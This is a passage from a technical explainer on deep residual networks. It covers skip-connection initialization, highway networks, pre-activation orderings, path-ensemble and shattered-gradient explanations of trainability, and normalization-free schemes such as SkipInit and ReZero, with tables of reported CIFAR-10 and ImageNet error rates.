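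Initialization matters a great deal. The two shortcut-only versions are the same network with different initial biases, and changing the bias from 0 to −6 cuts the error from 12.86% to 6.91%. A 1×1 convolution begins with random weights, which scramble the channels. Gradient descent has to turn all 54 random matrices into near-identities before a signal can pass cleanly through the network, and until then each layer receives a signal that the others have distorted. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, makes this harder. It keeps the corrections small when applied to a residual branch, but it suppresses the input itself when applied to a convolutional shortcut.

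The number of blocks also matters. In the 34-layer network of 2015, which has only 16 blocks, projections in every block gave slightly better results than identity shortcuts. Projections hurt training when many of them follow one another. The ablation shows that a long chain of shortcuts trains badly if it starts far from the identity. It does not show that learned shortcuts are harmful in general, because it does not include a 1×1 convolution that starts as an identity matrix.

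Even the results for gates are disputed. *Weighted Skip Connections are Not Harmful for Deep Nets*, by the GitHub user flukeskywalker, provides code for training a 110-layer ResNet and a 110-layer highway network on CIFAR-10. The accompanying summary attributes the 2016 conclusions about gates to mistakes in the experimental design and recommends trying gated connections on one's own problems. It gives no error rates, so it is a reason to be cautious about the 8.70% figure but does not yet refute it.

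Large language models, which also consist of residual blocks, have recently provided another test of the product argument. Hyper-connections replace the single path between blocks with several parallel streams and mix them at each layer with a learned matrix, so the direct term becomes a product of matrices. At DeepSeek, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, measured this product in a model with 27 billion parameters and four streams. Its worst-case amplification peaked at about 3,000, and the training loss jumped around step 12,000. They then restricted the matrices to non-negative entries, with rows and columns that each sum to one. Products of such matrices have the same property, so the average over the streams stays constant. In practice the restriction is approximate, but it kept the amplification below about 1.6, and the final loss was 0.021 lower than with ordinary skip connections.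 However, the unrestricted version had also beaten ordinary skip connections on all eight benchmarks, so some mixing was better than a strict identity even with an unstable product. Lyubinin (2026), in *TBP-mHC*, constructed matrices that satisfy the restriction exactly, and *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) repeats the argument that an unrestricted product may explode or vanish.

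### Highway networks and the question of priority

Gated skip connections appeared in very deep image classifiers before identity shortcuts did. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber described the gated design in *Highway Networks* in May 2015 and followed it with a longer paper in July. The ResNet paper came out in December.

In the longer paper, Srivastava and colleagues compared plain and highway networks with 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on the MNIST handwritten digits. They gave both kinds about 5,000 weights per layer and tuned each with a random search over 100 training settings. The plain networks trained well with 10 or 20 layers but did worse with more. The highway networks did about as well with 100 layers as with 10, and at 100 layers their loss was more than a hundred times lower than the plain network's. In pilot runs, highway networks with more than 1,000 layers also trained without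 stalling.

The ResNet paper calls highway networks "concurrent" work and names several differences. Highway gates have their own weights and depend on the input, while identity shortcuts have no weights. When a gate closes, the layer no longer learns a residual, whereas an identity shortcut always passes its whole input through. The paper adds that highway networks had not become more accurate at extreme depths, such as more than 100 layers. The highway results agree with this. On MNIST, the 100-layer network only matched the shallow ones, and on CIFAR-10, a 19-layer highway network reached 92.46% accuracy and a thinner 32-layer one reached 91.20%.

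Schmidhuber (2025), in *Who invented deep residual learning?*, challenges the usual credit for the idea with a timeline of its development. He co-wrote both highway network papers and the 1997 paper on long short-term memory, the recurrent network that inspired the highway gates.

Part of the dispute comes down to algebra. Srivastava and colleagues first write the highway layer with two separate gates:

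y = T(x)·H(x) + C(x)·x

When the gates T and C both equal one, the general highway layer, y = H(x)·T(x) + x·C(x), becomes the residual block, y = H(x) + x. For simplicity, "Highway Networks" sets C = 1 − T, so a layer that carries more of its input transforms less of it, and the two gates can never both equal one. The residual block is therefore a special case of the general formula, but not of the networks trained in the paper.

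The dates clearly support the claim that highway networks were first to show that skip connections make networks of 100 layers trainable. The two groups' first papers appeared seven months apart, so "concurrent" is a generous description. However, He and colleagues showed that accuracy on standard benchmarks keeps rising past 100 layers, and removing the gates was a substantive change if the 2016 ablation is right. How much credit each group deserves depends on whether the invention is the skip connection in a very deep network or the version without gates.

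Gates can also learn to route each image through its own selection of layers, which an identity shortcut cannot do. In a 50-layer highway network trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, Srivastava and colleagues found that only a few gates opened for each image, and different gates opened for different images. *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* nevertheless treats the two designs as one family, on the view that in both, a group of successive layers refines the same features step by step.

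### Five orders for normalization and ReLU

All the shortcut experiments of 2016 kept the ReLU after the addition. To get an exact identity, He and colleagues had to move it, and they noticed that it affects the next block in two ways. If yₖ is the sum in one block, the next block computes

yₖ₊₁ = f(yₖ) + Fₖ₊₁(f(yₖ))

The ReLU, f, changes what goes into the branch and also what goes along the skip connection. The branch needs a nonlinearity, but the skip connection does not. Applying f only in the branch gives

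yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + Fₖ₊₁(f(yₖ))

The path from sum to sum is now an exact identity. Since f comes just before the branch's first convolution, it is naturally counted as the branch's first step, hence the name pre-activation. Whether a ReLU is assigned to the layer before it or the layer after it matters in a residual network, unlike in a plain one, because the path splits into shortcut and branch between the two layers.

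A pre-activation network needs small adjustments at both ends. Normalization and ReLU follow the first convolution, before the path first splits into shortcut and residual branches. Another normalization and ReLU follow the last addition, before the final pooling.

Kaiming He and colleagues compared five orders of the same components. The table shows the orders for a two-layer block. BN stands for batch normalization, and "add" marks where the skip connection joins. ResNet-164 replaces the 54 two-layer blocks of ResNet-110 with three-layer bottlenecks and has about as many weights.

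| Design | Order of operations | ResNet-110 error | ResNet-164 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | conv, BN, ReLU, conv, BN, add, ReLU | 6.61% | 5.93% |
| BN after addition | conv, BN, ReLU, conv, add, BN, ReLU | 8.17% | 6.50% |
| ReLU before addition | conv, BN, ReLU, conv, BN, ReLU, add | 7.84% | 6.14% |
| ReLU-only pre-activation | ReLU, conv, BN, ReLU, conv, BN, add | 6.71% | 5.91% |
| Full pre-activation | BN, ReLU, conv, BN, ReLU, conv, add | 6.37% | 5.46% |

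Placing batch normalization after the addition rescales the signal on the main path in every block, and the training loss falls more slowly at first. Doing this in ResNet-101 raised the top-1 error on ImageNet from 23.6% to 24.6%.

Moving the ReLU to just before the addition keeps the shortcut an identity mapping, but the residual branch can then add only non-negative values. Values on the shortcut therefore never decrease from block to block, and the error rises to 7.84%.

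ReLU-only pre-activation also has an exact identity path, and its residual branch can output negative values, but at 110 and 164 layers it performs almost exactly like the original block. Full pre-activation, which differs from ReLU-only pre-activation only in the position of batch normalization, is the only design that clearly improves on the original. The exact identity path alone therefore does not explain the gain at these depths.

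### Easier optimization and better regularization

Pre-activation does the most for very deep networks. ResNet-1001 has 333 bottleneck blocks and 10.2 million weights. With the original blocks, it did worse on CIFAR-10 than the 164-layer network, and with pre-activation it did better:

| Dataset | Network | Original block | Full pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110, one layer per block | 9.90% | 8.91% |
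| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 6.61% | 6.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-164 | 5.93% | 5.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-1001 | 7.61% | 4.92% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-164 | 25.16% | 24.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-1001 | 27.82% | 22.71% |

With mini-batches of 64 images instead of 128, ResNet-1001 reached a test error of 4.62% on CIFAR-10. This result casts some doubt on overfitting as the explanation for the disappointing performance of the 1,202-layer network of 2015. The comparison is inexact because that network had nearly twice as many parameters, but ResNet-1001 shows that great depth on a small dataset does not in itself lead to poor test results.

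He et al. distinguish two effects of pre-activation, easier optimization and better regularization, and the training loss helps to tell them apart. Easier optimization should make the training loss fall faster or further. Better regularization should reduce the test error even though the training loss does not fall.

Pre-activation made ResNet-1001 easier to train. With the original blocks, its training loss fell very slowly at the beginning. With pre-activation, it fell quickly and ended lower than in any other network tested. Pre-activation also removed the need for the low learning rate that the original 110-layer ResNet required for its first 400 steps.

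The difference comes from how often the ReLU on the path sets negative values to zero. The input x of an original block is never negative, so x + F(x) drops below zero only where F(x) is negative enough to outweigh x. In a 164-layer network, training soon adjusts the weights so that this happens less often, and the ReLU then does little harm. With 1,000 layers it happens more often, and the additive formulas are no longer a good approximation.

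Shallower networks show the second effect. On both CIFAR datasets, pre-activation gave ResNet-164 and ResNet-110, the latter with one or two layers per block, a slightly higher final training loss than the original design but a lower test error. He and colleagues suspected that batch normalization was responsible. The original block normalizes the branch's output before adding it to the skip connection, so the sum that passes through the ReLU into the next convolution is not normalized. In a pre-activation block, every convolution receives normalized input. The original block and ReLU-only pre-activation performed almost equally, which fits this explanation because neither normalizes the sum before the next convolution.

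On ImageNet the gain again depends on depth. These are top-1 validation errors for one 320×320 crop per image, so they are not comparable with the ten-crop figures from 2015:

| Network | Original block | Full pre-activation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 21.3% | 21.1% |
| ResNet-200 | 21.8% | 20.7% |

The original ResNet-200 had a lower training error than the original ResNet-152 but a higher validation error, so it was overfitting. The pre-activation ResNet-200 had a validation error 1.1 points lower than the original's, more likely because of regularization than easier optimization. More varied cropping of the training images reduced the pre-activation version's error further, to 20.1%.

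Pre-activation makes little difference at more common depths. The gain is 0.2 points for ResNet-152, based on one result for each version. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 it is 0.24 points, while repeated runs of the original network in 2015 had a standard deviation of 0.16. All the comparisons favour pre-activation, so the advantage is probably real. But a ReLU on the main path evidently does little to hinder training in a network of 100 or 150 layers. Having a skip connection close to the identity, rather than none, makes a much larger difference.

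## Gradient paths and gradient correlation

Very deep networks train best when their skip connections stay close to the identity, but this does not explain why deep plain networks train poorly. Kaiming He and colleagues doubted that vanishing gradients were the cause, because the gradients in their plain networks had healthy norms. Two later papers offer different explanations. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, argue that most of the gradient in a residual network travels along short paths rather than through its full depth. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, argue that the gradients for different inputs are nearly uncorrelated in a deep plain network, and that skip connections preserve some of the correlation.

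### Three blocks, eight paths

Let y₀ be the input of three residual blocks with identity shortcuts. Writing out the output of the third block gives

y₃ = y₀ + F₁(y₀) + F₂(y₀ + F₁(y₀)) + F₃(y₀ + F₁(y₀) + F₂(y₀ + F₁(y₀)))

In a network with three residual blocks, the signal can go through or past the residual branch at each block, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths from input to output. One path skips every branch, three go through one branch, three go through two, and one goes through all three. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ paths. The 110-layer ResNet has 54 blocks and therefore about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ paths, while a plain network has only one.

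However, the output is not a sum of eight separate contributions, because the second branch receives y₀ + F₁(y₀) as a single input and contains a ReLU. Applying the branch to this sum gives a different result from applying it to y₀ and F₁(y₀) separately and adding the outputs.

For the gradient the expansion is exact, since backpropagation only multiplies by matrices. If Jᵢ is the Jacobian of branch i, then

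(I + J₃)(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₃ + J₂J₁ + J₃J₁ + J₃J₂ + J₃J₂J₁

Each of the eight terms is one path. The identity matrix is the direct path in the 2016 additive gradient formula, and the other seven terms are the paths through the branches. The paths are not independent, because every Jacobian depends on the values the whole network computed in the forward pass.

### Removing and reordering blocks

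To find out how much the paths depend on each other, Veit and colleagues damaged trained networks and measured the error without retraining them. They used a 110-layer pre-activation ResNet and a 15-layer VGG-style network, both trained on CIFAR-10. The VGG-style network had 128 channels in every layer so they could remove any layer without a mismatch in size.

Removing any single layer from the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. In the ResNet, removing a single residual branch while keeping its skip connection usually made no noticeable difference. Only removals in the blocks that shrink the feature maps had an effect, and it was modest. A 200-layer ResNet on ImageNet gave similar results.

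Removing more blocks raised the ResNet's error smoothly. With 10 of the 54 blocks removed, the error was about 20%, compared with about 6% for the intact network. With 20 removed, performance collapsed. Another test swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks of the same size, so that some late blocks acted before early ones. The error again rose smoothly as the order became more scrambled.

Veit and colleagues compare this to an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged. An ensemble also gets worse gradually as it loses members. Removing one block from a residual network halves the number of paths but leaves 2⁵³ intact, whereas removing a layer from a plain network breaks its only path.

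There is a simpler explanation for the same results. If each branch makes only a small correction to its input, removing one loses only a small correction. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, provide an expansion that makes this precise. They multiply every branch by a number λ and write the output of n blocks for an input z as

z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ Fⱼ′(z)Fᵢ(z) + terms of order λ³ and higher

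The second sum runs over all pairs of blocks with i before j, and Fⱼ′ is the Jacobian of branch j. When λ is small, the first sum accounts for most of the change, and it does not depend on the order of the blocks. Order affects only the terms in λ² and higher. Small corrections would therefore make a network tolerate both removal and reordering of blocks, even if it did not work like an ensemble.

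Veit and colleagues also tested a ResNet trained with stochastic depth, which switches off a random set of blocks for each mini-batch. Despite this training, the network tolerated the removal of blocks only slightly better than the ordinary ResNet did. The tolerance evidently comes mostly from the architecture and ordinary training.

### How long the useful paths are

Most of the 2⁵⁴ paths have medium length. The number of paths through exactly k branches is the binomial coefficient C(54, k), which is largest at k = 27. More than 95% of them go through 19 to 35 branches.

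To see which paths carry the gradient, Veit and colleagues ran a batch of images forward through a trained 54-block network, then sent the gradient back along a single path. The gradient went only through the branch at k randomly chosen blocks and through the skip connection at all the others. They repeated this 1,000 times for each path length k and recorded the norm of the gradient that reached the input.

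The gradient norm fell roughly exponentially with path length k. Multiplying the average norm at each length by the number of paths of that length gave the total gradient contributed at that length. Nearly all of the gradient across all lengths came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers), which make up only 0.45% of the paths in the network.

A toy case shows where such a range can come from. Suppose that each branch on a path multiplies the size of the gradient by the same number r. All paths of length k together then have the weight C(n, k)·rᵏ. Dividing by the total, (1 + r)ⁿ, gives a binomial distribution with the mean

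n·r/(1 + r)

For n = 54 and r = 0.25, the mean is 10.8 blocks and the standard deviation is 2.9. Two standard deviations on either side of the mean give a range of about 5 to 17 blocks, which matches the measured range. With r = 1, the mean would be 27, the same as for the unweighted paths.

Short paths also survive better when blocks go missing. If d of n blocks are removed, the share of paths of length k that remains is C(n − d, k)/C(n, k). For 54 blocks this gives:

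| Branches on the path | 1 block removed | 10 blocks removed | 20 blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 9% |
| 11 | 80% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.04% | Under 0.001% |

Veit and colleagues use this to explain why the network tolerates the removal of 10 blocks but not 20. The explanation is only approximate, since removing 10 blocks already destroys 92% of the paths of length 11.

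Adding up the gradient norms of individual paths also has a weakness. The sum of the norms equals the norm of the summed gradient only if all the path gradients point in the same direction. If they partly cancel, the total overstates the contribution of the longer paths, because there are so many of them.

### Training on short paths only

Veit and colleagues checked their conclusion by training a new network on short paths alone. For each mini-batch they picked 23 of the 54 blocks at random and trained only those, which gave an average path length of 11.5 blocks. The error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, and the difference was not statistically significant.

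This shows that training does not need the longest paths. However, it does not isolate the gradient's effect, because leaving out blocks also shortens the forward pass. Random removal also regularizes the network, which could make up for some loss of training signal.

Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path*. They kept the full forward pass and shortened only the backward pass. Their method adds up the gradients of all paths that go through at most k later blocks and ignores longer paths. Each block uses this estimate to compute the derivatives of its own weights. In a 54-block network, k = 54 gives the exact gradient.

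On CIFAR-10, a 110-layer ResNet trained with k = 4 was as accurate as one trained with ordinary backpropagation. With k = 0, each block receives the gradient only through the skip connections, yet accuracy was still about 85%. In that case the blocks learn much as models do in boosting, where each new model corrects the errors of the previous ones.

Four blocks is well below the range of 5 to 17 that Veit and colleagues measured. In the toy case with r = 0.25, paths through at most four blocks have only 1% of the total weight. Cancellation could explain the difference. If the gradients from different paths point in unrelated directions, their squared norms add up instead of their norms, and r² replaces r in the formula:

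n·r²/(1 + r²) = 54 × 0.0625/1.0625 ≈ 3.2 blocks

Paths through at most four blocks then account for 79% of the squared norm. This is only an illustration, and the two groups used somewhat different networks, but it suggests that the useful paths are even shorter than Veit and colleagues thought.

Longer paths become more important during training. Fagnou and colleagues compared their estimates with the exact gradient at different points in training and found that, towards the end, the estimates needed more blocks to match the exact gradient's direction. They suggest that the blocks first learn separately and later come to rely on each other's features. Veit and colleagues measured path lengths only in a trained network, so their range may not hold throughout training.

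In a chain of n blocks, the gradient can return from the output to block i along 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ paths, so early blocks receive it along many more paths than late ones. *CascadeFormer* (2026) reports that blocks with a larger share of the gradient during training tend to be more important in the finished network, with a rank correlation of 0.83 in ResNet-50. The association is strong, but early blocks could be important for other reasons, such as supplying the features that all later blocks use.

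### How far the ensemble analogy goes

The 2⁵⁴ paths of a residual network with 54 branches are all built from the same branches, with half of the paths going through any given branch, and one loss trains them together. Members of an ordinary ensemble have their own weights and train separately. Dherin and Munn call the analogy with ensembles "not exact" for this reason, although they present their expansion as a formal version of it. Veit and colleagues themselves say that residual networks behave like ensembles but are not strictly ensembles.

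An ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' predictions. In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether something similar holds for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which have 8 and 16 blocks. They switched the branches of the trained networks on and off in every possible combination, which gives 256 subnetworks for ResNet-18 and 65,536 for ResNet-34. The subnetworks' average output gave the same class as the full network for only 0.6% of images with ResNet-18 and 2.5% with ResNet-34.

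Yan and colleagues then measured how much the branches depend on one another. Let v(S) be the network's score for its predicted class when only the branches in the set S are on. The interaction of branches 1 and 2 is

v(1 and 2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(neither)

The alternating sum that measures the interaction between two branches is zero if their effects simply add. A similar sum for any larger set gives the interaction left after subtracting the effects of all its smaller subsets. The full network's score is exactly the sum of all these terms.

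When they squared the terms and grouped them by the number of branches involved, the group totals peaked at 5 of 8 branches in ResNet-18 and 10 of 16 in ResNet-34. Terms with at most three branches accounted for 14% in ResNet-18, whereas a collection of nearly independent short paths would have most of its weight there. These figures may overstate the role of large groups, because a term for ten branches adds and subtracts the scores of 1,024 subnetworks, many of which lack most of their blocks and may behave erratically.

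Making the branches smaller reduces the interactions, as the expansion in λ predicts. When Yan and colleagues scaled every branch of ResNet-18 to a tenth, the average number of branches per interaction fell from 5.0 to 1.1. But the network no longer worked at that scale, and even at half scale it agreed with its original prediction for only 5% of images.

These results do not contradict the deletion study, because the networks differ so much in depth. He and colleagues found that the layers of a deeper residual network change the signal less, so a network with 54 blocks could be close to a sum of small corrections, while one with 8 blocks is not. Testing all 2⁵⁴ combinations is infeasible, and Yan and colleagues note that deeper networks would need a way to estimate the interactions.

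Another test is to build the supposed ensemble directly. In *Multi-Residual Networks*, Abdi and Nahavandi (2016) put several residual branches side by side in each block and used fewer blocks. Their 14-layer network with ten branches per block had as many weights as ResNet-110 and reached a CIFAR-10 error of 6.42%, between ResNet-110's 6.61% with the original blocks and 6.37% with pre-activation.

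Abdi and Nahavandi took this as support for the ensemble view. It does show that short paths can be enough, since no path in the 14-layer network goes through more than six branches. It also shows that the sheer number of paths matters little. At each of the six blocks, the gradient can skip the block or take one of ten branches, so it has 11⁶, or about 1.8 million, paths. ResNet-110 has ten billion times as many and is no better. (Abdi and Nahavandi arrive at a much larger number because they count every combination of active branches as a path.)

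A network can still be too shallow to perform well. In a comparison of networks with 0.29 million weights, an 8-layer network with four branches per block had an error of 9.28%, while an ordinary 24-layer pre-activation ResNet had 7.75%.

### Shattered gradients

Good initialization and batch normalization already prevent vanishing and exploding gradients, yet deep residual networks still train much better than plain ones. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore looked for a problem that cannot be detected from the size of the gradient.

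Balduzzi and colleagues first built networks that turn one number into another, with 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer and random weights. They computed the derivative of the output with respect to the input at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually, like a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the gradient at one input could not be used to predict the gradient at the next. They call this loss of similarity "shattering". The gradients of a 50-layer residual network fell between these two cases.

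To measure it, they take the gradients ∇ᵢ and ∇ⱼ of the network's output with respect to one unit, for inputs i and j, and compute their correlation over all random choices of the weights:

R(i, j) = E[∇ᵢ∇ⱼ] / √(E[∇ᵢ²]·E[∇ⱼ²])

The proofs assume that each input activates half the units in every layer and that any two inputs have a quarter of the units active in common, as would happen if each unit were active with probability one half, independently for each input. In the experiments, this held on average with batch normalization. Without it, inputs to a plain network shared more and more active units as depth increased, because many units were always on or always off.

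For a plain network, the result follows from counting. Between a unit and the output there are L layers of N units each, so Nᴸ chains of connected units lead from one to the other. (These chains run from unit to unit, unlike the paths of Veit and colleagues, which run from block to block.) A chain contributes the product of its weights to the gradient if all its units are active. The weights are independent with mean zero, so different chains are uncorrelated. With the standard initialization for ReLU networks, the weights have variance 2/N. This gives:

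- The variance of the gradient is (N/2)ᴸ · (2/N)ᴸ = 1, because (N/2)ᴸ chains are active for one input.
- The covariance between two inputs is (N/4)ᴸ · (2/N)ᴸ = 1/2ᴸ, because only (N/4)ᴸ chains are active for both.

The gradient therefore keeps its size at any depth, but its correlation between inputs halves with every layer.

In a residual network without normalization, each block adds a skip connection that is the same for all inputs. The skip connection adds 1 to the factors by which each block multiplies the gradient's variance and covariance, so after L blocks the variance is (1 + 1)ᴸ = 2ᴸ and the covariance is (1 + ½)ᴸ. The gradient therefore explodes with depth, and the correlation is (3/4)ᴸ, which falls more slowly than in a plain network but still exponentially.

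Batch normalization inside the branch keeps the branch's output at a fixed size while the signal on the main path grows from block to block, so each new block has a smaller relative effect. If we also multiply each branch by a constant β, the variance grows only linearly, as β²(L − 1) + 1, and the correlation falls roughly as 1/(β√L) when L is large.

For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues give typical correlations of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1. The large-L formula cannot replace these values. With β = 0.1 and L = 100 it would give a perfect correlation of 1, since β²L is not yet large. The exact products in their appendix give the last two columns of this table:

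| Layers | Plain | Residual, no normalization | Residual, normalized, β = 1 | Residual, normalized, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.11 | 0.71 |

The correlation need not fall to zero even in an infinitely deep network. Balduzzi and colleagues considered a simplified highway layer that multiplies its input by √(1 − 1/L) and its branch by √(1/L), where L is the number of layers. As L grows, the correlation approaches 1/√e, or about 0.61, but each layer also changes its input less.

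### Why uncorrelated gradients slow learning

If the gradients in a mini-batch point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel in the average that determines the next step. For B gradients of length 1 with correlation ρ between any two, the average has a typical length of

√((1 + (B − 1)ρ)/B)

With 256 examples, the average gradient is 0.06 times as long as an individual gradient when the correlation ρ is 0, 0.32 times when ρ = 0.1 and 0.84 times when ρ = 0.7. At ρ = 0, each gradient is a healthy size, but the average is mostly noise. A step that lowers the loss for one image does not reliably lower it for the others.

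Shattering also undermines methods such as momentum, which adds up the gradients of recent steps and relies on the gradient changing slowly. If a small change makes the gradient completely different, old gradients don't help choose the next step. Even choosing a step size relies on the gradient staying similar over the length of the step.

Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They compared plain and residual networks of equivalent size with 2 to 50 layers, all with batch normalization. As depth increased, the gradients within a mini-batch came to resemble random noise much faster in the plain networks. The average gradient also shrank faster relative to the spread of the individual gradients.

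The theorems apply only to fully connected networks with random weights, before training. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns, but they leave open how it affects the rest of training. Taken literally, the formula would predict that the early layers of a 34-layer plain network receive gradients that are pure noise, yet the one He and colleagues trained classified most images correctly. This is possibly because layers near the output have few layers after them, so their gradients are still correlated and they can start learning first.

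### Where the two explanations conflict

Veit and colleagues believe that long paths carry too little gradient, and that residual networks avoid this vanishing gradient problem by providing short paths. Balduzzi and colleagues think the problem with long paths is that their gradients differ from input to input, regardless of how large the gradients are.

The healthy gradient norms that He and colleagues found in plain networks favour the second view. In the theory of shattering, a plain network's gradient has a variance of 1 at every depth, so its norm looks normal while its correlation disappears. If plain networks with batch normalization have no vanishing gradients, short paths cannot help by preventing them. The exponential decay that Veit and colleagues measured does not decide between the two views, because they measured it in the branches of a trained residual network, which have learned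 to make small corrections, unlike the layers of a plain network.

The two explanations also imply different outcomes for a plain network whose gradients start out correlated. Such a network has no short paths, so it should still train poorly if short paths are essential. Balduzzi and colleagues found that plain networks with the "looks linear" initialization, which prevents shattering, train about as well as ResNets.

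Short paths still have a place in the theory of shattering. A path that goes through k branches passes k layers of ReLUs, so its gradients for two inputs have a correlation of 1/2ᵏ. In a three-block network without normalization, all eight paths carry equal variance, and the average correlation is

(1 + 3 × ½ + 3 × ¼ + ⅛)/8 = 27/64 = (3/4)³

This equals the theorem's value for three layers. Making the branches smaller gives short paths more weight and raises the average. In the toy case with r = 0.25 and uncorrelated paths, the correlation over 54 blocks is about 0.2, compared with 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ for 54 plain layers. Short paths may therefore matter because their gradients agree between inputs, rather than because only their gradients are large enough to reach the early layers.

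A more recent experiment is consistent with either view. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) uses the second derivatives of the loss to measure how strongly pairs of layers are linked. In small fully connected networks of 8 to 12 layers, the link weakened roughly exponentially with the distance between layers in plain networks and much more slowly in residual ones. The plain and residual networks also differed in normalization, so the experiment does not show that the skip connections caused the difference.

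## Initialization, normalization and deep networks without shortcuts

The "looks linear" initialization lets plain networks train about as well as ResNets, so deep plain networks may fail mainly because of their starting point. A skip connection changes this starting point as well as the architecture. If the residual branch has a small output at first, the block starts close to the identity. To separate the two effects, we can keep the shortcuts and change the starting point, or remove the shortcuts and choose initial weights that make up for them.

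### How batch normalization shrinks the residual branch

Shortcuts alone do not make very deep networks trainable. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, cite earlier work in which skip connections without normalization only about doubled the trainable depth. With batch normalization, residual networks train at a thousand layers. De and Smith attribute this to batch normalization making the residual branch small relative to the skip path at the start of training.

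Their derivation uses pre-activation blocks with one layer per branch. Without and with batch normalization (BN), block k computes

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Wₖ·ReLU(xₖ)

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Wₖ·ReLU(BN(xₖ))

The values in x₁ have mean zero and variance 1. The weights are random, with mean zero and variance 2/N for a layer with N inputs. Since the weights are independent of xₖ, the branch's output is uncorrelated with xₖ and the variances add up:

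Var(xₖ₊₁) = Var(xₖ) + Var(branch)

Let v be the variance of the values that enter the ReLU. ReLU sets the negative half to zero, so its outputs have a mean square of v/2. The layer sums N of these outputs, each multiplied by a weight of variance 2/N, which gives the branch a variance of N · (2/N) · (v/2) = v.

- Without normalization, v equals Var(xₖ). Every block doubles the variance, which reaches about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ after 54 blocks. The branch and the skip path always contribute equally, so no block is close to the identity.
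- With normalization, v is 1 regardless of the size of xₖ. Every block adds 1 to the variance, so block k receives an input of variance k and its branch supplies only 1/(k + 1) of the output's variance. That is half in the first block, 9% in the tenth and 1.8% in the 54th.

The branch's values are thus about √k times smaller than those on the skip path. De and Smith checked the prediction on a randomly initialized convolutional ResNet using CIFAR-10 images. The variance grew in proportion to k, though slightly more slowly than predicted, probably because of the zeros that pad the image borders.

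The same calculation suggests why short paths dominate the gradient. In this model, the branch of block k carries 1/(k + 1) of the squared gradient that passes back through the block. If the paths are uncorrelated, the average number of branches on a path, weighted by squared gradient, is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/55 ≈ 3.6

This is close to the 3.2 blocks implied by Veit and colleagues' measurements under the same assumption, and to the four blocks that were enough for Fagnou and colleagues. The agreement could be partly luck, since the model describes random weights and Veit and colleagues measured a trained network. But the model offers a cause for the short paths, which Veit and colleagues observed but, as De and Smith point out, did not explain.

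The normalization has to be on the branch. Normalization on the skip path would reset the variance at every block, and the branches would stay large. De and Smith found that networks with normalization on the skip path do not train at large depths.

### SkipInit, Fixup and ReZero

If batch normalization helps by making the branch small, a single number should be able to replace it. De and Smith's SkipInit removes the normalization and multiplies each branch by a learnable scalar α:

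xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + αₖFₖ(xₖ)

They trained ResNets with twice the usual number of channels on CIFAR-10 and tuned the learning rate for each version. In the table, d is the number of residual blocks, and each figure is the average test accuracy of the best five of seven runs.

| Version | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| SkipInit, α starts at 1 | 93.0% | Failed | Failed |
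| SkipInit, α starts at 1/√d | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| SkipInit, α starts at 0 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| No normalization, block output divided by √2 | 92.4% | 88.9% | Failed |

All five versions have shortcuts, but only those that start with small branches train at 1,000 layers. Dividing each block's output by √2 keeps the variance at 1 at any depth, but training still fails, so a stable signal is not enough. Like a scaled shortcut, the division also shrinks the direct path's contribution, to about 7 × 10⁻⁹ of its original size over 54 blocks.

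SkipInit reaches a similar training loss to batch normalization but has slightly lower test accuracy. The gap in accuracy is more likely due to regularization than to optimization.

Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *ReZero is All You Need*, independently proposed the same multiplier with a starting value of zero. At first the weights in the branch receive no gradient, because α multiplies their gradient by zero. But α does receive a gradient, since changing it would change the output. After the first step α is no longer zero, so the branch begins to learn.

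Bachlechner and colleagues trained 32-layer fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how quickly the networks fitted the training images. ReZero was 7 to 15 times faster than the alternatives. Adding shortcuts without normalization made training slower than in a plain network. They also trained a fully connected ReZero network with 10,000 layers until it overfitted its training set. This shows that such a deep network can be trained, but not that the depth is useful.

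For convolutional ResNets, they kept batch normalization and added the multiplier. These are CIFAR-10 validation errors and the number of epochs needed to reach 80% accuracy:

| Network | Error | Error with ReZero | Epochs | Epochs with ReZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 6.27% | 6.58% | 20 | 15 |
| ResNet-110 | 6.24% | 5.93% | 23 | 14 |
| Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 6.38% | 5.43% | 26 | 12 |
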